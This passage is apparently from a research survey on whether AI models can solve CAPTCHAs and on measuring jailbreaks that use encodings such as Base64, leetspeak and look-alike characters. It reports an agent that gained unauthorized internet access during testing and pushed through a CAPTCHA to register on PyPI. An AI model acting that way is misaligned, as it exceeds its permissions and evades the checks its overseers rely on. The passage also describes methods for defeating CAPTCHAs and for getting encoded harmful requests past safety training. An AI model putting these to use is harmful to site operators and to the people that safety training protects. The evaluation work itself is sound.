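Models now do well on puzzles that mostly require recognizing what a picture shows. Wang and colleagues call a kind of puzzle broken when the seven models average more than 40% on it, and eleven of their 18 kinds are broken by this definition. The threshold is high, but retries make up for many failures. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p and each try is independent, it succeeds within three tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 78% for p = 0.4 and 94% for p = 0.6.

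GPT-5 clicked icons in the right order 10% of the time, so even some of the "hard" puzzles in the table are broken by the 5% standard that reCAPTCHA's makers used. The results still show that people solve the puzzles much more reliably than models do, which is the comparison that matters for a reversed test.

### Locating, counting and following movement

GPT-5 often described the right method for a hard puzzle and then gave the wrong answer. On one dice puzzle, it explained that it was counting only the top faces, added up the panels one by one and reached 92 instead of 69. Wang and colleagues suspect that it mistook side faces for top faces or counted some dice twice. On another puzzle, it described tracing a car's path to the end, then clicked more than 700 pixels from the right spot. In both cases, the model interpreted the instruction correctly but did not extract precise enough information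 from the image.

Wang and colleagues used this weakness to make a puzzle that models could already solve harder for them. Instead of selecting the square that contained an animal, the solver had to click on each of the animal's visible eyes, to within 15 pixels. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to zero, because it missed the eyes or, when the animal was in profile, clicked where the hidden eye would be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23.3% of the puzzles. The researchers expect people to find the new version easy but report no human results for it.

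Some of Liu and colleagues' puzzles require the solver to combine information from several moments in an animation. In one, a word is visible only because a patch of visual noise moves differently from the noise around it. People typed the word correctly every time, and all six models failed every time. The agents saw the web page as a series of screenshots, and no single frame contains the word, so the failure may come from the way the agent captures the page. A model that received video might do better.

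Other low scores also reflect how the researchers ran the test. Two worked examples raised GPT-5's success on a rotation puzzle from zero to 50%. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, a hint about strategy raised Gemini 3 Flash's success from 15% to 100% on a puzzle that involves clicking red dots as they appear. Across all 27 kinds of puzzle, however, such hints raised its success only from 3.2% to 6.4%. Zhang and Zhou greatly improved accuracy by cropping the picture and having the model reread the instruction. On slider puzzles, average accuracy rose from 10.8% to 80.3%, although the models only had to describe the movement, not perform it.

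The form of the question also matters. Zhang and Zhou asked eleven models a yes-or-no question about dice puzzles, whether the dice added up to a given number. The models averaged 49.8%, about what random guessing would score, so the result does not show that they read dice better than GPT-5, which scored zero.

Across all the new puzzles, the six models scored between 0.9% and 5.9%, while people scored 98.8%. The gap is this large partly because Liu and colleagues kept a kind of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. Their results therefore show that such puzzles exist, but not how common they are among tasks people find easy. The people who scored 98.8% had a background in computing. Eight people without one, including two with a primary-school education and one in their eighties, solved 85.2%, and the oldest solved 66.7%.

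### Cost and time

Wang and colleagues cite earlier estimates that human solving services charge between 0.5 and 2 cents a puzzle and get 80% to 90% right. They calculate that GPT-5 could solve the broken kinds of puzzle for less than 10 cents per success, and that the hard kinds would cost 10 to 100 times as much. The model might therefore have cost more than a person even on an easy puzzle.

The differences between models were much larger on the new puzzles. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning level, solved eight puzzles in 135 attempts and cost $3,122, or about $390 per success. Gemini 3 Flash cost $6.50 for 519 attempts, or roughly 40 cents per success. That is only about 20 times the top rate for a person, so Liu and colleagues' description of automated attacks on their puzzles as "financially ruinous" at any budget fits GPT-5.2 but not Gemini 3 Flash.

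More reasoning also takes more time. People needed an average of 31 seconds for the new puzzles, while models that reasoned at length could take 16 to 77 minutes on a complex one. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its Mythos 5 agent had gained unauthorized internet access during testing and then struggled with a CAPTCHA while trying to register with PyPI, an online index of Python software (Capelouto, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, 2026). InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026) reports that the agent read the distorted letters correctly but spent more than two minutes at a time on picture puzzles, so its answers arrived too late, and it got through only after speeding up.

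Newer models may already solve more of these puzzles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a game of CAPTCHA-like challenges.

### A solver that learns from use

The benchmarks measure models that stay the same from one puzzle to the next, but an attacker can also build a solver that improves with each puzzle. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) combines two programs to solve Google's photograph puzzles. A small detector recognizes an object in about 4 milliseconds, but only if its training covered that kind of object. A larger vision-language model takes 225 milliseconds and can recognize many more kinds. The solver uses the detector's answer when its confidence is at least 70% and the larger model's answer otherwise. Together they named the object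 correctly in 85.4% of test images, compared with 75.5% for the detector alone and 80.5% for the larger model alone.

The larger model's answers also serve as training labels for the detector, so nobody has to label images by hand. After training on ten pictures of taxis, about as many as two puzzles provide, the detector recognized 96% of new ones. It did worse with boats, recognizing 48% after six pictures, probably because a rowboat and a yacht look different. Learning a new object also made it somewhat worse at recognizing those it had already learned.

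Salman and Bicakci then considered how a CAPTCHA operator could respond. The detector is public, so an operator can calculate small pixel changes that mislead it. The researchers limited the change to 4 of the 255 brightness steps at each pixel, which a person would barely notice. The detector's accuracy fell from 83.1% to zero. The larger model's accuracy on the same pictures fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%, because the changes were calculated to mislead the detector. The solver could therefore use the larger model to label the altered pictures and retrain the detector on them.

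The researchers simulated a year of this contest in twelve monthly rounds. Each month the operator trained its own copy of the detector, calculated new pixel changes against the copy and applied them to the puzzles. The solver then labeled the altered pictures and retrained. In some versions the labels were always correct, and in others they came from the larger model, which was right about 70% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the operator knew the order of the solver's training pictures. The table gives the detector's average accuracy on altered pictures.

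| Labels | Operator knows training order | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Yes | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| All correct | No | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| About 70% correct | Yes | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| About 70% correct | No | 58.9% | 62.3% |

Retraining brought every version back to between 60% and 64%, well short of the 83% the detector had scored on unaltered pictures. The less accurate labels did almost no harm to this recovery, and they made the detector harder to attack in the first place. Pixel changes calculated against the operator's copy work on the solver only if the two programs respond to small changes in similar ways. The larger model's mistakes changed the solver's training in ways the operator could not reproduce, so the two programs responded less similarly. The mistakes also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

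The simulation gave the solver an important advantage because the operator never attacked the larger model and, in the researchers' scenario, did not know whether the solver had one. Pixel changes that misled both programs would also have corrupted the labels, and Salman and Bicakci did not test how well the solver would recover.

In a test on Google's live demonstration page for reCAPTCHA, without any special pixel changes, the solver passed all 100 sessions and solved 87.9% of the 206 puzzles on the first attempt. The median session took 35 seconds.

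## Telling a safe refusal from a failure to read

Evaluators usually score a safety test by counting how many harmful requests a model refuses, or how many it helps with. Neither count shows whether the model understood the request. In Maddula's Quad-State study, Mistral 7B answered a Base64-encoded request for ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. It answered two other encoded requests with a recipe for tomato sauce and instructions for folding a paper airplane. An evaluator who checked only for harmful help would record all three replies as safe.

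A model that misreads a harmful request can also appear to have complied with it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages that models handle poorly, such as Zulu and Guarani, and sent them to three small models. Under a common rule that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, the translations succeeded 96.0% of the time. When a language model instead checked whether the replies gave specific and convincing help, the success rate was 2.7%. The researchers read 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

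### Four outcomes instead of two

Maddula sorts responses into four groups:

- Harmful compliance: the model understood the request and gave usable help, even if it began with a warning.
- Safe response: the model understood the request and gave no usable help, whether it refused, explained the danger or suggested something harmless.
- Comprehension failure: the reply shows that the model misunderstood, for example by answering a different question or calling readable text illegible.
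- Indeterminate: the reply is empty, garbled or too incomplete to classify.

The last group keeps technical faults from being mistaken for safety. A sixth model in the study, GPT-OSS 20B, returned nothing to the 300 Base64 requests. Maddula reran 46 prompts from the affected part of the run without a length limit and got an answer to every one, so the settings had caused the empty replies. The main results exclude this model.

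The study began with 300 harmful plain-text requests, written by a language model, on subjects such as hacking, fraud and harassment. Fixed rules turned each request into six other written forms. The study gave all seven forms once to each of five small open-weight models (models anyone can download and run): Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. This produced 10,500 responses. A simple rule labeled short refusals as safe and empty replies as indeterminate, and a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, judged the rest.

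The last column below, calculated from Maddula's counts, gives harmful compliance as a share of the responses labeled harmful or safe, the two groups in which the model supposedly understood the request.

| Written form | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate | Harmful, if understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% | 0% | 22.9% |
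| Emoji | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% | 0% | 20.3% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% | 0% | 17.3% |
| Look-alike characters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% | 0.47% | 18.1% |
| Leetspeak with emoji | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% | 0.73% | 3.8% |
| Leetspeak, look-alikes and emoji | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% | 0.73% | 3.7% |
| Base64 | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% | 1.33% | 0.4% |

No distortion raised the overall rate of harmful compliance. Emoji and invisible characters hardly affected comprehension, and the two Gemma models were safer when requests contained them. Gemma 2 9B gave harmful help on 12.00% of plain requests but on less than 1% of requests with either distortion.

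The emoji and invisible characters may not have caused this improvement, because both versions also put the request inside a question. Sentence form alone can affect refusals. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports the highest refusal rates for harmful requests phrased as commands (100%) or statements (98%). Those phrasings also had the highest refusal rates for harmless requests (25% and 30%).

### Counting only what the models understood

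Leetspeak produced 36 harmful responses and 906 safe ones. With all other responses excluded, the harmful rate is 3.8% (36/942), compared with 22.9% (343/1,496) for plain text. This sixfold drop seems to show that the models were safer with leetspeak whenever they could read it.

Much of the drop comes from counting proportionally fewer responses from Mistral 7B, which produced 1,053 of the study's 1,232 harmful responses. It misread 253 of its 300 leetspeak requests, so its share of the understood responses fell from a fifth for plain text to at most a twentieth for leetspeak.

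| Harmful share of understood responses | Plain text | Leetspeak with emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 273 of 299 (91%) | 25 of 36–47 (53–69%) |
| Other four models | 70 of 1,197 (5.8%) | 11 of 895–906 (1.2%) |
| All five | 343 of 1,496 (22.9%) | 36 of 942 (3.8%) |

The figures are ranges because the published tables do not break down indeterminate responses by both model and form. If Mistral 7B had kept its one-fifth share, the overall leetspeak rate would have been between 12% and 15%. So roughly half of the apparent improvement comes from Mistral 7B, the least safe model, dropping out.

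The rate also fell within both rows, but that doesn't prove the models became safer. A model has to read a request to give harmful help with it, but it can refuse without reading it, and Maddula counts a short refusal as a safe response either way. Suppose a model can read 50 of 100 distorted requests and gives harmful help with 10 of those. It refuses 25 of the 50 it cannot read and answers the other 25 with nonsense. The 25 refusals bring the "understood" group to 75 responses, so the harmful rate appears to be 13% when it is 20% among the requests the model could read.

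Models sometimes refuse requests they have not understood. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that see what their user sees, scores refusal and understanding separately. Baichuan refused a request about secretly recording someone, but judged the same request harmless when the researchers asked about it. Gemini correctly identified the harm but still suggested places to hide the camera. Overall, models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they did not. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model understood the request.

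### New failures

Overall rates do not show how many new failures a distortion causes, because new safe responses offset them. For each of the 343 harmful plain-text responses, Maddula also checked how the same model responded to the same request in every other form. Subtracting the responses that stayed harmful from a form's total harmful responses gives the number of new failures, which come from the 1,157 cases that were not harmful in plain text.

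| Written form | Harmful in this form | Also harmful in plain text | New failures | Share of 1,157 | Harmful in plain text, safe here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 253 | 207 | 46 | 4.0% | 82 |
| Emoji | 304 | 278 | 26 | 2.2% | 65 |
| Invisible characters | 258 | 240 | 18 | 1.6% | 102 |
| Leetspeak with emoji | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0.9% | 67 |
| Leetspeak, look-alikes and emoji | 36 | 32 | 4 | 0.3% | 65 |
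| Base64 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.2% | 34 |

Four of the 1,157 were comprehension failures rather than safe responses, too few to matter much. Of the study's figures, the number of new failures is the closest to what the reversed test counts. These failures are only candidates, because nobody checked whether people could read the messages and each model answered each form only once.

At least 23 of the 26 emoji failures came from Mistral 7B, whose harmful responses rose from 273 on the plain requests to 296 on the emoji versions. It had handled only 27 plain requests without giving harmful help, so the emoji form removed nearly all its safety behavior. The look-alike failures are spread more widely, because Mistral 7B can account for at most 27 of the 46. At least 19 therefore came from models that usually respond safely.

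Chance could explain many of the new failures that appear under a distortion. Let p be the probability that a model gives harmful help with a particular plain request. If an evaluator sends the unchanged request twice, the probability that the first response is safe and the second harmful is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. A model that responds inconsistently will therefore show new failures even if the distortion has no effect, along with about as many failures that disappear.

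The look-alike results for the four safer models fit this pattern. Together, these models gave 70 harmful responses to plain text and 77 to look-alike characters. At least 19 responses became harmful, so at least 12 others must have stopped being harmful. The emoji results for Mistral 7B do not fit the pattern, because at least 23 responses became harmful and at most four stopped being harmful. Maddula tested all 30 combinations of model and distortion for such an imbalance and found a significant increase in harmful compliance only in this one.

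A test of this kind detects only a net change. If look-alike characters made some requests more dangerous and others less so, the two effects would cancel out and the test would find nothing. The test is also weak when few responses change. Llama 3.1 8B went from two harmful responses to seven, so it had at least five new failures. Even if those were the only changes, chance would produce a split that uneven one time in 16.

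### How much refusals vary anyway

A model's responses to the same prompt can vary by chance because it normally picks each token at random from a range of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Maddula used the default settings of the program Ollama. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Ollama's documented default temperature is 0.8, unless a model's own configuration changes it.

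*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured the resulting variation on 876 harmful requests in plain text. Four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labeled every answer as refusal, partial help or full help. Over the 20 runs, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label varied over five runs was 5.1% at a temperature of zero, 17.2% at 0.7 and 23.6% at 1.0. At 0.7, a single answer disagreed with the majority of the five on 7.2% of requests.

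These rates are several times the new-failure rates in the Quad-State study, but they can't be applied to it directly. Some of the changes Larsen counted were only between refusal and partial help, and counting partial help as refusal cut the average share of unstable requests from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text, which Maddula's categories do not include, were also far less stable than the rest. Still, a background rate of a few percent is plausible and would be enough to produce most of the new failures in the table.

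A model with a 1% chance of giving harmful help on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of giving it at least once in 90 attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 unchanged harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each. With Llama 3.1 8B, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response when the model always chose the most likely token, but 74.0% did so at least once in 10,000 random samples. "Safe in plain text" therefore has to mean that the rate of harmful responses is below a stated limit, because few requests have a rate of exactly zero.

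Ordinary rewording can also change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to get past the safety training. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst of the 25 phrasings. If a distortion caused the same increase, it would look like a serious weakness, but the model might be sensitive to any change in wording.

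In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 25 variations of each of about 65 requests that each model had refused, and labeled the responses by hand. GPT-4o gave at least partial help with 4.37% of the variations and GPT-4.1 with 5.28%. For 27.7% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1, at least one variation got such help. If every request had been equally likely to get help when reworded, these shares would have been about 67% and 74%, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. Some variations asked only for a general description, which may deserve a different answer, so some of the differences in the models' responses may be appropriate.

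Newer models also respond inconsistently to repeated prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took harmless prompts that models had refused and sent each one four more times. Claude Opus 5 sometimes refused and sometimes complied on 30 of 354 prompts (8.5%), and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 of 568 (1.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least consistent of the six models, at 13.6%. The study also found that a filter separate from the model accounted for nearly three-quarters of Claude Opus 5's refusals on one set of harmless prompts. If distorting a prompt changes whether a commercial model refuses it, the change may therefore come from a filter rather than the model's safety training.

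### Refusing everything

A model can also look safe because it refuses anything written in an unusual way. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by pairing 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics and sending both sets to four small models. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

| Model | Plain text: harmful | Plain text: harmless | Look-alikes: harmful | Look-alikes: harmless |
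|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

When requests were written in look-alike characters, Llama 3.1 8B stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, while Qwen2.5 7B mostly continued to. Testing only harmful requests would miss this difference, because all four models seem about equally safe on those. Zhang and colleagues measure it with the harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B's harm gap fell from 82 percentage points to zero.

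When Zhang and colleagues separately asked the models to restate the distorted requests in ordinary text, the models succeeded with 88% to 98% of them, so they could still read most of the requests. Mistral 7B could not restate any requests written in another alphabet, the bold letters used in mathematics. It refused all of them, harmful and harmless, so a study that sent only harmful requests and counted refusals would have given it a perfect score.

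Zhang and colleagues' distorted requests came with a sentence announcing that the text was encoded, and they found that this sentence sometimes affected refusals more than the distortion did. When they put it in front of ordinary text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the harmless requests, so the announcement alone caused most of the change. For Qwen2.5 7B, the change came from the distorted characters, with almost no effect from the announcement.

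Maddula's look-alike requests had no such announcement, and Mistral 7B gave harmful help with 59% of them. The two studies used different requests, so their rates for this model are not directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason to report the surrounding prompt with any refusal rate for "look-alike characters."

### Checking the judge

Most studies can't have people read every response, so they use a language model as judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than chance. People labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The result therefore describes difficult cases, but it still applies to new failures because a new failure is by definition a response that some judge has flagged. The judges were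 also sometimes wrong when they agreed almost unanimously, so a second automated judge cannot replace human readers.

Some judges err mostly by flagging safe responses, others by missing unsafe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 500 responses as unsafe and missed only three unsafe ones. All 43 began with a refusal and went on to discuss the subject harmlessly. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge missed 26 violations in 270 responses and raised ten false alarms. A judge can also be inconsistent. Larsen found nine requests for which the judge gave different labels to five identical responses from Qwen 2.5.

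Zhang and colleagues used a judge that was instructed to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request. The judge therefore labeled bare distorted text as a refusal in all 1,500 trials, although the text contained no refusal. The researchers list twelve faults they found in their own measurements and conclude that six of them made models look safer than they were. They suspect that such faults survive because people have no reason to look for a mistake when a result shows no successful attacks.

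The Quad-State study checked its automated judge against one person, who labeled 150 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on 93 of 100 responses chosen at random, and the person confirmed all 14 that the judge had called harmful. Agreement was much lower on the distinction that matters most for distorted text, between a safe refusal and a failure to read. The person reviewed 29 responses from the leetspeak and Base64 forms that the judge had called comprehension failures and confirmed only 19. The person labeled six of the others safe, two harmful and two indeterminate.

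Two errors in a sample of 29 could change the leetspeak result. If the same share of the 547 leetspeak comprehension failures were actually harmful, that would add about 38 responses to the 36 already counted as harmful. The sample is far too small to establish the true share, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 22%, but the harmful rate for leetspeak could easily be twice the reported 2.40%.

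### What a sound test needs

The Quad-State study had only one of the five controls that these problems call for. It checked its judge, but it had no human readers, no separate comprehension check, no harmless requests and no repeated sampling. Maddula acknowledges most of these gaps.

The human readers should see whole messages and should not have seen the plain versions, because, as Seth and colleagues point out, legibility depends on context and background knowledge. Having readers type what they read gives a clearer result than asking them whether a message looks legible. Most of Maddula's look-alike characters are visually identical to the originals, so messages written with them would probably pass this test.

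The comprehension check needs a separate prompt from the safety test. The evaluator can ask the model to restate the distorted message in ordinary words, then compare the answer with the original. The comparison should tolerate small errors. Zhang and colleagues at first required a nearly exact match. When they relaxed this rule, 328 results across two models changed from "could not decode" to "decoded".

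Harmless requests should match the harmful ones in topic and go through the same distortion. They show whether the model can carry out a distorted request at all. If the distorted prompts also contain an added question, emoji or announcement, both sets need a version with that addition but no distortion, so that the evaluator can tell which change had the effect.

Repeated sampling requires the most resources. If 20 responses to a plain request contain no harmful one, the true rate of harmful responses could be as high as 14%, and lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 responses. Doing this for 300 requests and five models would require 150,000 responses to plain text alone, 14 times as many as the Quad-State study collected in total.

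A two-stage design would need far fewer responses. The evaluator first samples every request once, as Maddula did, and then resamples only the apparent new failures. For the 46 look-alike cases, 100 fresh responses to each version would total 9,200, fewer than the original study collected. The final rates should exclude the first responses, because the evaluator picked these cases for having failed. This design would miss requests that fail only rarely, but it would show which of the 46 failures are repeatable.

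Finally, people should label a sample of the judge's decisions for each distortion, including responses that the judge called safe or misread. In Maddula's random sample, the human reader considered one of the 68 responses that the judge called safe to be harmful, an error rate of about 1.5%. This is almost as high as the new-failure rate for invisible characters. When failures are this rare, people may have to read every candidate, which would have meant 46 pairs of responses for the look-alike characters.

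## Altered characters in typed text

How much a change to typed text affects a human reader is a poor guide to how much it affects a language model. People read the shapes on the screen, while a model receives only a sequence of numbers, one for each token. Replacing a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet changes those numbers, even though the text looks the same to a reader. An emoji at the end of a sentence is obvious to a reader but leaves the tokens for the words unchanged.

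### One sentence in six altered forms

Most language models split text into tokens by byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains. Computers store each character as one or more bytes. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large body of text into bytes, finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often and merges it into a new token. It repeats this many thousands of times. The tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. "Doctor" is common enough to become a single token, but "doctro" is rare, so the merging stops early and leaves fragments.

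The table shows how the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 splits versions of the sentence "Dr Smith is a doctor". The split of "doctro" comes from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), and the other splits follow from the tokenizer's rules.

| Change | What a person sees | Tokens for the altered part | Tokens in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dr Smith is a doctor | Smith; doctor | 5 |
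| Typo | Dr Smith is a doctro | do / ct / ro | 7 |
| Jumbled inner letters | Dr Simth is a doctor | Sim / th | 6 |
| Look-alike letters (Cyrillic о) | Dr Smith is a dоctоr | d / о / ct / о / r | 9 |
| Digits for letters | Dr Smith is a d0ct0r | d / 0 / ct / 0 / r | 9 |
| Added emoji | Dr Smith is a doctor 🩺 | doctor, plus one or more for the emoji | 6 or more |
| Invisible character between all letters of "doctor" | Dr Smith is a doctor | every letter and every invisible character separately | at least 15 |

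**Typos.** A reader sees a familiar word with a small error in it, while the model receives fragments that depend on the tokenizer. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". In *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), one-letter errors increased the number of tokens by only 8% on average. A typo can also replace one whole token with another. "Weak" and "week" are both single tokens, but when Altıntaş and colleagues asked for the number of days in a "weak", 6 of their 14 models got it wrong.

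Jumbling a word's inner letters leaves the first and last letters in place and preserves the word's length and all its letters. Byte-pair encoding doesn't use these similarities because it merges only adjacent symbols. When "Smith" becomes "Simth", the fragment "Sim" also begins "Simon" and "Similar", and nothing in the token itself connects it with "Smith".

**Look-alike letters.** The Latin o and the Cyrillic о look the same in most fonts but have different codes. A tokenizer learns almost no merges that mix the two alphabets, so a word breaks into separate tokens wherever a letter is replaced. The foreign letters can also affect the language of the reply. In Maddula's study, Llama 3.1 8B wrote Cyrillic text in its responses to 23 of 300 English requests with look-alike letters.

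**Digits for letters.** A zero looks like an o, so a reader can still recognize "d0ct0r". Many tokenizers separate digits from letters before merging characters, so they always split the word into several tokens. Some also split long numbers into groups of up to three digits. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "1337", the traditional leetspeak spelling of "leet", into "133" and "7".

**Emoji.** Adding an emoji leaves the original tokens intact, but replacing a word with an emoji removes that word's tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues replaced "Japan" with the Japanese flag in "The capital of Japan is". Several tokenizers turned the flag into two tokens that stand for the letters J and P, which still hint at the country. Two others had no token for the flag and substituted a general marker for unknown symbols, so the input to their models no longer identified the country.

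A zero-width space is an invisible character that marks where software may break a line and takes up no room on the screen. Someone reading a sentence that contains zero-width spaces sees only the plain text, but the tokenizer processes each one like any other character.

Models have plenty of practice with unusual splits because ordinary writing produces them. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of "strawberry" that differ only in capital letters and in the space or punctuation mark before the word. GPT-4's tokenizer needs 22 different tokens to write them, and the model has to learn that they refer to the same fruit. *Broken Tokens?* found that models cope well when researchers split unaltered text in unusual places. An altered word is harder because its letters have changed as well as its split.

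### What people can read

Jumbling the inner letters of words reduced reading speed by 11% in the experiment by Rayner and colleagues. The researchers jumbled only about 40% of the words, so a fully jumbled text would probably slow people more. Jumbling affects comprehension less than speed. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, young and older adults answered 96% of comprehension questions correctly on average, with no significant difference between normal sentences and sentences with swapped letters. People often don't notice such misspellings, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit.

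Replacing letters makes reading much harder than moving them does. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which similar-looking inner letters, as in "pncblem" for "problem", doubled reading time. Dissimilar inner letters, as in "prkylem", tripled it, and dissimilar first letters quadrupled it. Comprehension fell in every version except the one with similar-looking inner letters. These results suggest that some typos hinder reading more than others. Swapping two letters is a mild change, but hitting a neighboring key usually substitutes a letter that looks nothing like the right one.

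People can also recognize distorted shapes very quickly. In *Deciphering CAPTCHAs*, Hannagan, Ktori and colleagues (2012) tested whether people solve text CAPTCHAs by slow guesswork or by the fast, automatic process of ordinary reading. They showed 24 French-speaking students a pattern of scrambled CAPTCHA fragments, then a string from reCAPTCHA for 50 milliseconds, then a clearly printed string of letters. The students had to decide whether the printed string was a real word. They were faster and made fewer mistakes when the CAPTCHA had spelled the same word, although 50 milliseconds is too short for deliberate guessing.

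An ordinary printed word helped more than a CAPTCHA did, so the distortion still reduced the benefit. The experiment tested only single words with wavy, tilted letters, and it measured how much faster people recognized a second word rather than how often they could name the first. Hannagan and colleagues mention that a brief glimpse of "M4T3R14L" similarly helped people recognize "MATERIAL". Readers may therefore need little practice with leetspeak when the digits resemble the letters and the word is familiar.

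### What models can read

In 2023, GPT-4 could already read text that most people would find very hard to read. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters of every word in 418 sentences from recent news, so that "Jon Rahm won the" became "oJn amRh wno het". They asked models to restore the original sentences, then counted the single-character edits still needed to correct each answer. GPT-4 removed 95% of the differences. Weaker models came fairly close to GPT-4 when the first and last letters stayed in place, but most did much worse when all the letters were scrambled.

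Restoring a sentence does not show that a model can use its contents, so Cao and colleagues also asked 346 questions about scrambled passages. They scored the models by

(A_scrambled − A_random) / (A_original − A_random),

where each A is accuracy with one version of the passage, and the random version replaces the letters with arbitrary ones. Subtracting A_random removes the credit for answers that a model could guess without the passage. GPT-4 scored 87.8% with every word fully scrambled. This is impressive, but a fully scrambled message does not qualify for the reversed test unless people can read it too, and Cao and colleagues did not test any readers.

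*Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examined how three Llama models recover a jumbled word. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or a fragment of one) as a vector, a long list of numbers. The study compared the vector for the original word with the vector for the jumbled word's last token, using a score that equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The two were unrelated at the input. By the final layer, words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled scored close to 1, while words with all of them scrambled reached only about 0.5.

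Wei, Gao and colleagues found that removing the surrounding words made almost no difference, but they tested only words of at least ten letters, such as "relationship". Few words that long share all their letters with another word. Context may matter more for short words, which would fit Sperduti's finding that it distinguishes jumbled words such as "form" and "from".

Altıntaş and colleagues measured how much different changes to text lower a model's accuracy. They trained 14 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their tokenizers, then tested them on altered versions of 40 easy questions that nearly all the models could answer. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each model lost on the altered English questions.

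| Change | Average loss | Range across the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 11% | 3–28% |
| Typos | 15% | 8–24% |
| Scanning errors, such as 0 for O | 16% | 10–20% |
| Emoji in place of a word | 24% | 11–33% |
| Full-width letters, as used in East Asian text | 57% | 7–73% |
| Letters in circles or parentheses | 67% | 19–81% |

The models had answered about 95% of the plain English questions correctly, so a 67% loss leaves them at about 31%, not far above guessing on questions with four options. People can read circled letters without much trouble, but with models of this size, these changes would mostly produce comprehension failures. One model lost far less than the others on full-width and circled letters because its tokenizer, XGLM's, converts them to ordinary letters first.

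Broken tokens can't be the only reason for the losses. One of the 14 models used ByT5, which treats every byte as a token, so it has no whole-word tokens to lose. It still lost 17% of its accuracy on English typos, slightly more than the average. On look-alike letters it lost 6%, less than the average. Differences this small are uncertain with only 40 basic questions, but there is no evidence here that working with single bytes protects a model from English typos.

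Within a single tokenizer, the number of extra tokens can predict the damage well. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a fine-tuned model lost 72% of its right answers when a zero-width space was added after every character, and 57% when every letter with a Cyrillic look-alike was replaced by it. When only 10% of the letters were changed to Cyrillic, it lost 5.7%. Across 16 conditions, the ranking by growth in token count almost matched the ranking by lost answers, with a correlation of 0.96. Extra tokens do much more harm when they come from breaking up words than when they come from added text. The model lost only 16% of its right answers when 300 words of neutral text were added after the message.

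These are mostly small models, and larger ones may cope better. Altıntaş and colleagues found little improvement with size in the range they could train. The average loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters and 22% at seven billion. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with errors introduced at a rate of 10%.

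| Task | Plain text | Neighboring-key typos | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 88% | 77% | 87% |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 95% | 79% | 88% |
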